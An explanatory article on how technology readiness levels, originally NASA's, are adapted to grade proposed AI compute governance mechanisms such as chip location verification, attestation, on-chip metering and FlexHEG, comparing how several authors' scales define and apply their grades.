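# Technology readiness scales applied to AI governance mechanisms

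## What technology readiness levels are and which AI governance mechanisms they grade

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that shows how far a technology has progressed from an observed scientific principle (1) to proven use (9). NASA developed the scale for spacecraft, and defence ministries, research funders and engineering firms have since applied it to many other technologies. Since 2024, several writers on AI policy have used it, or a shorter scale based on it, to grade proposed ways of verifying or enforcing rules on AI. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty such mechanisms into four classes and ties each class to a band of the nine levels. A grade here means the level or class that a particular author gives a mechanism.

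These grades can easily influence policy. A legislator who reads that a chip-location method is close to deployment may decide to require it by law, and whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the author meant by "close".

### Where the scale came from

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version of the scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The agency moved to nine levels during the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short white paper from NASA headquarters, gave each level a description, an example and a rough indication of the cost of reaching it. NASA's present definitions keep much of its wording.

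The scale then spread among organisations that buy or fund technology. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Department of Defense was taking unfinished technology into its programmes and recommended wider use of readiness levels. The department endorsed them for major new programmes in 2001. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the same decade and set out its own definitions in its *TRL Handbook*. An international standard, ISO 16290, followed in 2013, and in 2014 the European Union built the levels into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. The numbers stayed the same throughout, but some organisations have tailored the definitions to their own products, as GAO's *Appendix VIII* records.

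### The nine levels

NASA's current definitions come from its procedural requirements for systems engineering (NASA, 2023). The middle column of the table keeps the official wording, and the right-hand column describes in plain words what the developers have at each level.

| Level | NASA's definition | What the developers have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed research on the underlying science |
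| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | A written account of a possible use, still speculative |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof-of-concept of critical function and/or characteristics | Analysis and experiments that bear out the key predictions |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | A rough working model that performs as predicted on the bench |
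| 5 | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment | A better model that works under the stresses that matter most |
| 6 | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A realistic prototype, with problems of scale addressed, that works under such stresses |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | A realistic prototype that works in the actual setting |
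| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The final product, qualified for its intended setting |
| 9 | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations | The final product, with a record of use in a real mission |

A breadboard is a rough assembly, often of off-the-shelf parts, that demonstrates a function without matching the final product's size or shape. A brassboard uses as much of the final product as possible and can run under simulated operating conditions, but it is not yet fully engineered to the final standard.

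Even NASA's own documents differ on the definition of level 6. The 2023 requirements use "relevant environment", while another NASA table, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, uses "operational environment" in its definition but "relevant" in the hardware description beside it. Under the 2023 document's rule for such conflicts, its own definitions prevail, so level 6 needs a relevant environment and level 7 an operational one.

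### One device on its way up

NASA illustrates levels 3 and 4 with a fibre-optic gyroscope, which measures how fast a spacecraft is turning. Two beams of laser light travel in opposite directions round a coil of optical fibre. If the coil is rotating, one beam has slightly further to go, and the two come out of step by an amount that depends on the speed of rotation. Physicists call this the Sagnac effect.

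Level 1 is published research on the effect. Level 2 is a proposal on paper to use it in a rotation sensor. At level 3, engineers model the laser source, the fibre loop and the measurement of the phase shift. They also run experiments to support the critical parts of the idea, which are getting the light into the fibre and detecting what comes out. At level 4, they join a laser diode, a fibre and a detector into a breadboard and show in the laboratory that it measures rotation about one axis.

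NASA's example stops there, but the definitions make it fairly clear what would have to come next. NASA defines a laboratory environment as one that does not account for the conditions the device will meet in use. Our gyroscope has so far worked only at room temperature on a steady table. The launch will strain every joint, and in orbit one side of the coil may warm faster than the other, which can produce a phase shift that looks like rotation.

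For level 5, the engineers build a brassboard with a realistic power supply and mounting, and run it in a chamber that reproduces the temperature swings and the vacuum. The chamber provides a relevant environment, which is the part of the real setting that tests the critical risks, chosen to stress whatever is new in the design. Level 6 requires similar conditions but a much more faithful prototype, such as a complete three-axis unit. Because the engineers have to choose the stresses, a gyroscope can reach level 6 even if they overlook one that would have broken it.

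At level 7, the prototype must be tested in its operational environment, which for space hardware means space. Level 8 is for the finished unit once it has passed qualification. NASA's examples are the Cassini and Galileo probes after engineers had qualified them but before launch. The gyroscope reaches level 9 after it has worked on a mission. Moving through the levels tends to take years. Chevrons, the saw-tooth edges that quieten some jet engines, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a rise that one NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

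The line between relevant and operational environments is not always clear. Mankins discusses a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid. No chamber on the ground can combine the weightlessness, vacuum and temperature that act on it, so only space would count as a relevant environment, and level 6 would already require a flight. His level 7 also specified a "space environment". NASA now writes "operational environment", which covers aircraft and ground systems as well. For software, it means the platform the program will run on.

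### What the scale was for

*Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, by the British innovation network KTN, explains that NASA wanted to buy many technologies, at different stages of development, for large and complex missions. A mission manager choosing a gyroscope, a solar panel and an engine cannot be an expert in all three. The levels gave managers a common measure of how much each part had been tested, and so how risky it was to use in a spacecraft that nobody could repair afterwards.

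Mankins describes levels 6 and 7 as large steps meant more to give managers confidence than to advance the research. He expected only technologies that were both mission-critical and relatively risky to go through level 7. He put the cost of reaching level 5 at several times that of level 4, and the cost of level 7 at a significant fraction of that of level 8, which is typically the most expensive step.

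A level also applies to a particular design. When engineers propose a major improvement to a fuel cell that has flown for years, the old cell stays at level 9 and the improved design starts near the bottom of the scale.

The stresses in NASA's examples are physical, such as a temperature of 30 kelvin, a vacuum, or the vibration of a launch. They can be severe, but they do not adapt to exploit a design's weak point. For example, if a mirror holds its shape at 30 kelvin in the test chamber, conditions in space will not change in response.

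Suppose a rule limits what the owner of an AI chip may do with it, and a device on the chip reports whether the owner obeys. The owner is the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and a regulator or a foreign government is the verifier, the party that checks. A prover who wants to break the rule has good reason to look for conditions the designers forgot to test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much earlier work on chip security aimed to protect users' secrets from attackers, whereas here the users themselves may be the attackers, with the hardware in their own building. A mechanism is governance-grade if it works for a cooperative owner and also holds against one who tries to defeat it. NASA's definitions have no separate level for resistance to such an owner, so anyone who borrows them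 has to decide where it fits.

### The mechanisms that authors grade

Most of the candidates are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into an AI chip, or attached to it, that report on its use or restrict it. Chips attract interest because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere. O'Gara and colleagues also note that a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Some of the mechanisms need new chips, while others might need only a change to the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

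Chip location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its replies. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a private key unique to it, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Real internet traffic is slower and takes detours, so converting delays into distances takes some care, but measurements from several landmarks narrow the chip's position to a region. An owner who delays the replies only makes the region larger, and a regulator can respond by assuming the worst. The more serious risks are that the owner finds an unusually fast private line, which makes the chip look nearer than it is, or copies the key out of the chip and answers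 from another place.

The rule in question is the US export control that restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved chips through third countries to get around it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have the Department of Commerce implement location verification for advanced chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

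A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. It becomes useful for governance when combined with attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. The device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the verifier. Later it measures part of its own state, such as the firmware it has loaded, and signs the result. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. Someone who has tampered with the enclave itself may still be able to obtain a genuine signature on a false measurement. Attestation could help enforce rules about conduct that a developer would rather keep private. For example, a regulator might require a safety test on a model,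 and the enclave could run the test and sign the result without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Training attestation is a more ambitious mechanism that gives outsiders evidence they can check that a developer trained a model in the way it declares. One method uses the enclaves just described, with the chips signing measurements of their work during training. Another is the training transcript, which O'Gara and colleagues trace to a 2023 proposal by Shavit. The developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training, along with a record of the data and settings. A verifier can then repeat the computation between two snapshots and check whether the first leads to the second. With either method, the verifier also needs to know which chips took part, since a developer could otherwise document one training run accurately and leave another out.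 Such evidence would help enforce rules about the content of training, such as a ban on data useful for building weapons, or an agreement between states on which models each may train.

On-chip compute metering counts the work a chip does, in arithmetic operations or a proxy such as clock cycles, and reports the count under the chip's signature. The rules it would support already exist in part. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Ansari observes that such regimes have relied on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A meter on each chip would not be enough to check them, because a training run is spread across many chips. If each of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations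 a second, together they pass 10^25 in about 29 days, but each has done only a ten-thousandth of the total, so a verifier has to add up the counts from the right chips without including any chip twice.

The cheapest way to build the meter would be to adapt the performance counters already in chips such as Nvidia's H100, but their designers meant them for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware. Another design, proposed by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On Ansari's figures, 10,000 such blocks would take up at most half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, so the meter also enforces a limit. Offline licensing uses this idea. A chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, which is a signed digital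 key good for a fixed amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator obtains another licence. A serial number on the licence keeps the owner from using it twice, and a device number ties it to one chip.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the checking in a separate secure processor instead. Petrie and colleagues proposed placing this "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, where it would check every instruction and every data transfer to or from the chip against agreed rules. A rule might cap the total computation in a training run or the number of chips that may work together. The intended users include states that have signed an agreement and do not trust each other to keep it. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but it is also a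 single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has yet published a measure of how much passing all its traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

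## The readiness scales in use and how they define their levels

NASA's scale has nine levels, each with its own test. The newer scales for AI governance mechanisms mostly have three or four levels, with their own definitions. These definitions can greatly change a mechanism's rating. For example, a rough prototype that has worked only in a laboratory is at about level 4 on NASA's scale, but could qualify for the top level on one of the newer scales.

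### High, Medium and Low

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, use the simplest of these scales. The three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They list 35 interventions that governments could use to stop or restrict dangerous AI development, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers, and give each of them one grade for technological readiness:

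- High: no technological hurdle stands in the way of the intervention.
- Medium: putting it into practice would still take significant effort.
- Low: it "lacks even functional prototypes", and nobody has yet settled important parts of the idea.

They grade 15 interventions High, 12 Medium and 8 Low.

High is defined by obstacles, Medium by effort, and Low by prototypes and how fully anyone has specified the idea, so an intervention can fit two levels at once. For example, continuous government oversight of data centres, with inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras on site, faces no technological hurdle and is graded High. It would also take significant effort to set up, which meets the definition of Medium.

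Most of the High grades belong to legal or organisational measures that need little or no new technology, such as espionage, mandatory reports on what models can do, limits on the open release of models, and protected channels for whistleblowers. A High grade also does not require a record of use, whereas NASA gives level 9 only to something that has already worked on a mission. The verified shutdown of a chip factory, for example, is graded High, with satellite images and electricity monitoring as the means of checking. The 15 High grades therefore do not represent 15 mature technologies. The three interventions that explicitly rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms are all graded Low.

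Barnett and colleagues assigned the grades themselves and call their assessments preliminary best estimates. They explain how they judged whether a given plan for halting AI depends on an intervention, but they give no similar rule for choosing between High, Medium and Low, and they do not tie each grade to particular evidence. That seems reasonable for a first sort of 35 very different measures in a short workshop paper, but a reader who doubts a grade has to redo the assessment to check it.

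### Four bands with TRL numbers

The scale Ansari published in April 2026 is explicitly linked to NASA's. Each of its four bands has a range of TRLs and a short description. The table shows these bands and the three grades above beside NASA's levels. Barnett and colleagues give no TRL numbers, so the table places their grades by wording alone.

| NASA's levels | What NASA requires | Four-band scale (April 2026) | Closest of the three grades | Where the four-band wording departs from NASA's |
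|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | A prototype that works in the actual setting (7), a qualified final product (8), a record of use (9) | Currently deployable: "functional prototypes or production systems exist" | High | A prototype counts wherever it has worked |
| 4–6 | A working model on the bench (4), a better one under the relevant stresses (5), a realistic prototype under such stresses (6) | Near-term: "requires engineering effort but no fundamental research" | Medium | The gloss describes work still to do, not tests passed |
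| 2–3 | A written concept (2), experiments on the critical function (3) | Requires R&D: "technically plausible but lacks working prototypes" | Low | No experiments are necessary |
| 1 | Research on the underlying science | Speculative: "conceptual proposals without clear implementation pathways" | Low | A proposed use counts as 1, where NASA would give it a 2 |

The top band differs most from NASA's original scale. NASA already expects prototypes below level 7, and its level 7 differs from level 6 mainly in the setting where the prototype has to work. Ansari's description of the band does not mention a setting.

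Workload classification probably gets a higher grade this way than a NASA reviewer would give it. The method uses signals such as power draw and network traffic to infer whether a group of chips is training an AI model. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on datasets such as MIT Supercloud have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. He rates the method currently deployable where the cloud provider cooperates, and near-term where someone may be disguising the work. The evidence he gives for the higher rating is accuracy on datasets, and he mentions no trial in a provider's daily operations. A NASA reviewer would probably assign level 4, for a working model tested in a laboratory, or level 5 if the data were realistic enough to count as a relevant environment. The method falls in the band for levels 7 to 9 because a functional prototype exists.

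The definitions also overlap. A mechanism with a functional prototype that still needs engineering work fits both "currently deployable" and "near-term". One that has no prototype but needs only engineering to build one fits both "near-term" and "requires R&D". For example, Ansari rates a registry that tracks each AI chip from factory to destruction as near-term, and describes proposals for it but no working version. NASA's levels leave less room for overlap because each level from 3 upward is defined by what has worked and under what conditions.

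At the bottom of the scale, Ansari's levels are about one lower than NASA's definitions would give. NASA's level 1 comes before anyone has formulated a use, whereas Ansari's speculative band is for proposals, which have a use by definition. One such proposal is multiparty control, in which a large training run could start only after every party to an agreement had signed it cryptographically. NASA's definitions would put this at level 2, because its application has been formulated. The difference probably matters little, since nobody could rely on a mechanism at either level, but it means that Ansari's TRL ranges are better read as approximate labels than as the result of applying NASA's tests.

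Ansari rates remote disablement, in which an authority refuses to renew a chip's licence, "requires R&D" on technical grounds and "speculative" on political ones, because many states would not accept letting a foreign authority disable their chips. A reader who sees only the lower rating could easily conclude that engineers do not know how to build the mechanism.

Ansari's summary table has 26 entries for 20 mechanisms because six appear in two bands. Eight entries are currently deployable, seven are near-term, eight require R&D and three are speculative. In the text he gives nine mechanisms two ratings, but the table omits one rating for three of them. For instance, controls on chipmaking equipment are partly deployable in the text but only near-term in the table. Counting every rating in the text gives a similar distribution of nine, eight, nine and three.

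The eight deployable entries are cloud providers' records, workload classification, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, control of access to cloud services, export controls, and licensing based on developers' reports. None of them is a function built into a chip, though readers might well assume they all are because the taxonomy calls its mechanisms "hardware-level".

### How Ansari chose between grades

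Ansari assigned the April grades alone, from published literature. He points out that they do not come from an expert panel or an independent readiness review, and that classified or proprietary work may be further ahead. He graded each mechanism by the most advanced state documented in the public literature, and where sources disagreed about readiness, he used the more conservative assessment.

The rule about the most advanced state pushes grades up and the conservative rule pushes them down, but they can work together if they do different jobs. Suppose two papers describe the same prototype, one as ready for use and the other as needing two more years of engineering. Under the first rule, the grader looks at this prototype and not at an older, cruder one. Under the conservative rule, the grader then settles the disagreement between the papers by choosing the lower grade.

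The two rules give opposite answers when sources disagree about what exists, as when one paper reports a working prototype and another says there is none. On-chip compute metering comes close to this. The H100, which is already on the market, has performance counters that tally operations, and these could be taken as the most advanced documented state of the idea. But Barnett and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, grade on-chip mechanisms Low, which on their definition means that not even functional prototypes exist. Ansari chose "requires R&D", which is probably right for a meter that has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. We cannot tell whether he followed the more conservative source or decided that a counter meant for debugging does not yet qualify as a meter.

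In at least one case, Ansari seems not to have followed the conservative rule. He rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, and Barnett and colleagues' High grade for periodic inspections supports this. He also cites Wasil and colleagues, who by his account hold that such methods need some additional research but no fundamental breakthrough, which is very close to his own definition of "near-term". Brundage and colleagues judged the most demanding level of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, not yet feasible. The more conservative assessment would have been near-term at best. Perhaps Ansari reasoned that inspectors can walk into a data centre today, which is hard to dispute. If so, he based the grade on his own judgement, and a second grader who followed the published rule would have reached a different one.

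Both examples also show that Ansari's evidence included Barnett and colleagues' grades, so when the two agree about a mechanism, we should not count them as two independent opinions.

### The same four names with new definitions

Five months later, in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) graded a different set of mechanisms, twenty ways of governing AI while people are using it, a stage known as inference. Examples are counting the units of text in each request and filtering what a model produces. He describes the readiness scale as identical to the one in the April paper. The bands have the same names, but their definitions are new, and the paper gives two versions of them.

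| Band | Definition in the text (September 2026) | Definition in the table (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A commercial technical substrate is in production use at a major provider | The same, with a note that this concerns the substrate's availability and not "governance-grade completeness" |
| 2. Near-term | "technical substrate exists, integration or scale-up required" | The same, with "roughly 2 to 3 years" |
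| 3. Requires R&D | "technical substrate is partial" | "Foundational research exists but key components are missing", with "roughly 5 to 10 years" |
| 4. Speculative | "no technical substrate exists yet" | "Exists as an academic concept; no production-stage implementation" |

A substrate here is the existing technology on which someone could build the mechanism. The definitions no longer include TRL ranges. The bands now have their own numbers, which run in the opposite direction to NASA's, so 1 is the most ready grade on this scale and the least ready on NASA's.

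The definition of "currently deployable" has become stricter in that a prototype no longer qualifies and something has to be in production. It has also become looser, because the product need not be the governance mechanism itself. For example, several vendors offer tools that test a model and record the scores, and Ansari counts reports on what a model can do as deployable. None of the vendors cryptographically signs the results so that an outsider could trust them, and he rates signed reports "requires R&D". He is open about this distinction, but readers who see only the total number of deployable mechanisms could easily miss it.

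A mechanism's rating can depend on how the levels are worded. In the April paper, Ansari described attestation on the H100 as commercially deployed for cloud security and rated a governance mechanism built on it as near-term. The September definition would make that mechanism "currently deployable", because it requires only a commercial substrate in production use. The H100's performance counters could arguably move on-chip metering from "requires R&D" to "currently deployable" in the same way, with no further engineering.

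In the September paper, Ansari rates fifteen mechanisms currently deployable, two near-term, two as requiring R&D and one speculative. In April, only eight of 26 entries were deployable. The difference is weak evidence that rules on the use of AI are much closer to being enforceable than rules on hardware, because some of it comes from the new definition and some may come from how he chose the mechanisms. He kept a candidate only if it had an academic source and some vendor evidence, which could be a product feature or a documented lack of one. He dropped two candidates that no vendor offered and that had at most one academic source each. A rule like this tends to remove immature ideas before the grading begins. Rules on use may well be much closer to being enforceable anyway, since AI companies already meter, log and limit what their customers do for commercial reasons.

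The lower bands are harder to apply consistently. For example, Ansari rates as "requires R&D" a mechanism that would attach a certificate to each output, showing which model and input produced it. Yet he writes that the mechanism has an academic substrate but no production-stage implementation, which is almost word for word his table's definition of "speculative".

Ansari rates measuring the power that each request consumes as speculative, because nobody has developed such figures as a governance tool. Data centres have power meters, chips report their own power use, and by his account only product decisions keep the figures from customers. The September version of workload classification would record which parts of a model handle each request. Vendors also generate this data internally without releasing it, but Ansari rates this mechanism near-term.

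The durations appear only in the table, and they leave a gap, since a mechanism that needs four years fits neither range. They also have no defined end point. In the April paper, Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Whether that amounts to "roughly 5 to 10 years" depends on whether the period ends when the first chip works or when most data centres have one. NASA's levels don't have this problem because they describe what has already happened, not how long future work will take.

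Ansari also extended his conservative rule to academic sources that do not discuss adversarial conditions, for which the grader should assume an adversary rather than a cooperative user. This is hard to reconcile with a top band based on commercial availability, especially since he assesses resistance to attack separately, in a matrix of adversaries. A grader who applied the extended rule strictly would have to lower at least some of the fifteen deployable ratings.

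In other ways the September grades are easier to check than the April ones. Ansari names the four vendors whose documentation he used, gives the date of each snapshot, and had a second person re-grade seven of the twenty mechanisms.

### Grades for feasibility and for progress

The High, Medium and Low grades in Krawec's (2026) *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* look like readiness levels, but they measure what she calls general feasibility. She examines 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and considers whether each could have an equivalent for AI. She bases her assessment on how technically complex the tool would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would be willing and able to set it up, and whether it could be in place within about a year or would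 take much longer.

She discusses three of the tools in detail, and her reasons for rating them have little to do with how far the technology has matured. She rates a public database of news, company announcements and research on AI development High, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers Medium, because some developers already publish information about their models but the scheme would depend on their goodwill. She rates hardware inventories, in which operators list all the equipment in a data centre, Low, because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

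Barnett and colleagues grade periodic inspections to verify a data centre's chips High, meaning that no technology is missing, while Krawec gives a Low grade to the inventories those inspectors would check, because an institution is missing. Both grades can be correct, but they would appear to contradict each other in a single table headed "readiness". Krawec's grade also shows how a combined score can hide its parts. The institutional question alone seems to have decided it. The technical answer must be fairly encouraging, since an inventory is essentially a list, but the grade doesn't show that.

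Amodo's *Verification SITREP* uses a different kind of label. It tracks work on checking AI workloads by recomputation, in which a server repeats part of a developer's declared work and compares the results. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo grades recomputation server security, physical security and audits as "not on track", and adversarial testing of recomputation as "not started". Lucid has an interest in these gaps because it develops verification technology and cites them as a reason for its own project.

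Labels such as "not on track" compare progress with a plan. A technology can be on schedule or behind it at any level of maturity, so these labels have no equivalent among the TRLs. They can still help funders decide where to direct grants.

Lucid also defines a milestone, the "attacked pilot", that a readiness scale could borrow. It is a complete system on operating hardware, running live workloads, that outside testers have tried to break under an agreement to publish the results. The company hopes to achieve one within 18 months on two servers with eight H100s each, though it concedes that sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has. The milestone requires both a real setting and a deliberate attack. NASA's level 7 requires only the real setting, and neither version of Ansari's top band requires both.

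### Three, four or nine steps

A scale with fewer levels suits cases where evidence is thin and the mechanisms are of very different kinds. Barnett and colleagues had to grade espionage and whistleblower programmes alongside chip features, and placing a whistleblower programme at level 6 instead of level 5 would mean little. Having only three grades also leaves fewer boundaries for graders to argue over. The drawback is that each grade covers a wide range of progress. A mechanism can go from a vague idea to successful experiments on its critical parts and still be graded Low because it has no functional prototype, so a funder who paid for those experiments would see no change in the grade.

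A four-level scale has no middle level, so an undecided grader has to place a mechanism in the upper or lower half. On Ansari's April scale, the boundary between the halves separates mechanisms that need engineering from those that need research. This is probably the most useful distinction for a legislator, because engineers can often plan their work and estimate its cost, while research may fail.

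But Ansari's bands for levels 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 are wide. From level 5 upward, the test conditions for a governance mechanism ought to include an owner who wants to defeat it. A mechanism could pass that test for the first time and still be graded near-term, as it was before. Similarly, the band for levels 7 to 9 includes both a first prototype in one data centre and a product that has been in service for years.

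Using all nine levels would preserve these differences and let a policymaker compare a chip mechanism with technologies from other fields. It would also require enough evidence to distinguish each level from the next. For many AI governance mechanisms, the public record is a handful of papers, often without a working model. Someone who has read a circuit design can be fairly confident that it is below level 4, but may struggle to justify rating it 3 rather than 2. In that case, a single number would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

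Readers can convert a level 5 into a broad band such as "near-term", but they cannot recover the level from the band. This is a good reason to grade on the nine levels where the evidence allows, give a range such as 2–3 where it does not, and keep the broad bands for summaries.

The number of steps probably matters less than whether they all describe the same thing. A scale could have only three steps: no working model, one that works on the bench, and one that works in a data centre whose operator is trying to defeat it. This would be cruder than any of Ansari's scales, but two graders with the same evidence would have much less to disagree about.

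## Deciding what is being graded: a part, a variant or a whole system

Two graders using the same scale and evidence can disagree because one is grading a part and the other the device that contains it. Authors have graded FlexHEG, the secure processor in a sealed enclosure that checks an AI chip's work, both ways. Ansari rates the claims FlexHEG could verify as "requires R&D", his band for levels 2 and 3. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) grades the parts separately, on a key that goes up to level 6. Both ratings can be right, since a device can be at level 2 while some of its parts are at level 6.

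### The parts of FlexHEG

The memo divides the device into four layers, each with several possible mechanisms.

| Layer | What it does | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | Decides whether a computation complies with the rules | Analysis of the planned computation, such as its maximum number of operations; firmware that several parties sign and renew |
| Compliance inputs | Give the processor the facts it needs | An interlock, which sends instructions through the secure processor before the AI chip can run them; performance counters or traces of the running program; authenticated messages from other secure processors; a tamper-protected clock; optionally, the chip's location |
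| Tamper detection and enforcement | Detects an intrusion and disables the chip | An electrically active mesh around the chassis; a method that senses intrusion by radio; a permanent self-disabling mechanism, such as a reactive material that destroys the chip with heat |
| Offline power | Keeps the protection working when nobody has plugged the chip in | Power during shipment; batteries; a fail-safe that destroys the chip if the power runs out |

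A footnote in the memo colour-codes readiness from red (level 2) through orange, yellow and purple to blue (level 6). The aim is to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and to bring every mechanism to level 7 or above by the end of the project. The memo gives no readiness level for the assembled device.

*A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) describes the usual way to work out a system's level, which is to break the system into components and give it the level of the lowest one. If a device cannot do its job without a part that exists only on paper, the device exists only on paper too. By this rule, one red mechanism would put FlexHEG at level 2.

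But this holds only if the device needs the red mechanism. The mesh and the radio method are two ways of detecting an intrusion, and location is optional. If the radio method were at level 2 and the mesh at level 5, the builders could use the mesh without waiting for the radio method. A grader should therefore find the most ready adequate option for each job, then take the lowest level across all the jobs. A grader who took the lowest colour on the page might rate FlexHEG too low.

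The target of level 7 for every part is also hard to interpret. NASA's definitions refer to components at levels 4 and 5, a system or subsystem at level 6, and a system prototype at level 7. A clock cannot be a system prototype by itself, so it reaches level 7 when a larger device that contains it works in its operational environment. If that device is FlexHEG, all the parts reach level 7 at the same time as FlexHEG. If it is another product, such as a payment terminal, the clock might reach level 7 years earlier, but we would learn much less about FlexHEG from its level.

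### Parts that work separately

A system's readiness level can be no higher than that of its least ready component, and it can be lower. NASA gives the example of the equipment that points a small satellite. An earlier satellite with the same control modes had operated in orbit for 90 days, but it only had to control its direction to within 5 degrees. The new satellite needs tighter control, so engineers must add a reaction wheel, which turns the satellite by spinning. The satellite must also last longer, which exposes it to more radiation. The engineers therefore cannot simply copy the earlier satellite's level. According to a note in the example, the level depends on integration as well as on the least ready component.

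FlexHEG's enclosure is in a similar position. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) assess six components without assigning TRLs. They point out that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for over 20 years, and that IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified to the highest level of the relevant US standard. Level 9 seems fair for that use. But an AI chip gives off much more heat, which may interfere with the tamper sensors, and its connections may be more extensive or more delicate.

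Petrie and colleagues estimate that a chip giving off 700 watts of heat, cooled through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall, or 62°C if the outside were at 20°C. The result is encouraging, but it is a calculation about one possible design, and level 3 would also require experiments. So an enclosure could fairly get a 9 or a 2, depending on what is inside.

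Some problems arise only when engineers connect the parts. A false alarm from a tamper sensor is a nuisance on a test bench, but if the sensor is wired to a self-destruct mechanism, each false alarm ruins an expensive chip. The sensor then has to meet a higher standard than it did alone.

Making the secure processor a separate chip, as Petrie and colleagues favour, creates a more serious problem. They chose this design partly because outsiders could audit it more easily, but they concede that someone might intercept AI chips in the supply chain, before assembly, and use them without restrictions. This could happen even if the processor, the enclosure and the sensors were all at level 9. One remedy is to pair the two chips cryptographically, so that the AI chip will not run without its own secure processor. Their report lists how to do this securely as an open question. The FlexHEG memo also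 treats integration as separate work, and it excludes the security of the assembly chain from its scope.

The ordinary levels already take some account of integration. Under ISED's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale*, which the Canadian government uses, level 4 requires joining the basic components to establish that they will work together. If the object being graded is FlexHEG, it cannot be at level 4 until someone has connected its processor and enclosure, even if each has passed level 6 by itself. If the object is the processor alone, only the connections inside it count. A grader therefore has to define the object's boundary before deciding which connections matter.

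### A separate number for integration

Some engineers prefer to grade the connections explicitly. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a manual for readiness assessments, lists "integration readiness level" and "system readiness level" among its terms. Brian Sauser and colleagues, then at the Stevens Institute of Technology, proposed the system readiness level in 2006. It combines the TRL of each part with an integration level for each pair of parts that must work together. The integration scale usually runs from 1, where engineers have identified an interface between two parts, to 9, where the connection has worked successfully in a mission.

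Suppose a device for limiting an AI chip has three parts: a processor at level 6, a meter at level 4 and an off-switch at level 2. The minimum, 2, describes the device better than the mean, 4, because the off-switch is only an idea and the device cannot yet limit anything. A grade of 4 would suggest that a rough working model of the device already exists.

The connections between the parts may be even less mature. The processor has to work with both the meter and the off-switch, which have no direct connection to each other. Suppose the engineers have made the processor compatible with the meter (integration level 3) but have only identified its interface with the off-switch (level 1).

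To calculate the system readiness level, we first divide every level by 9, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. For each part, we take its own level and add the level of every part it connects to, multiplied by the integration level of that connection. We then divide by the number of terms:

- Processor: (6/9 + 3/9 × 4/9 + 1/9 × 2/9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.28
- Meter: (4/9 + 3/9 × 6/9) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33
- Off-switch: (2/9 + 1/9 × 6/9) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.15

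The mean of these three results, about 0.25, is the system readiness level. If both connections were at level 9, the same three parts would score about 0.48. The difference comes from the unfinished work on the connections, which does not affect the mean or minimum of the TRLs.

We can't safely average or multiply TRLs. Bakke and Haskins (2018) point out that the scale is ordinal and that each level depends on reaching a milestone, unlike a metre, which has a fixed relation to other units. Averaging assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but we can't tell from the scale whether the gap between levels 2 and 4 is the same size as the gap between levels 4 and 6.

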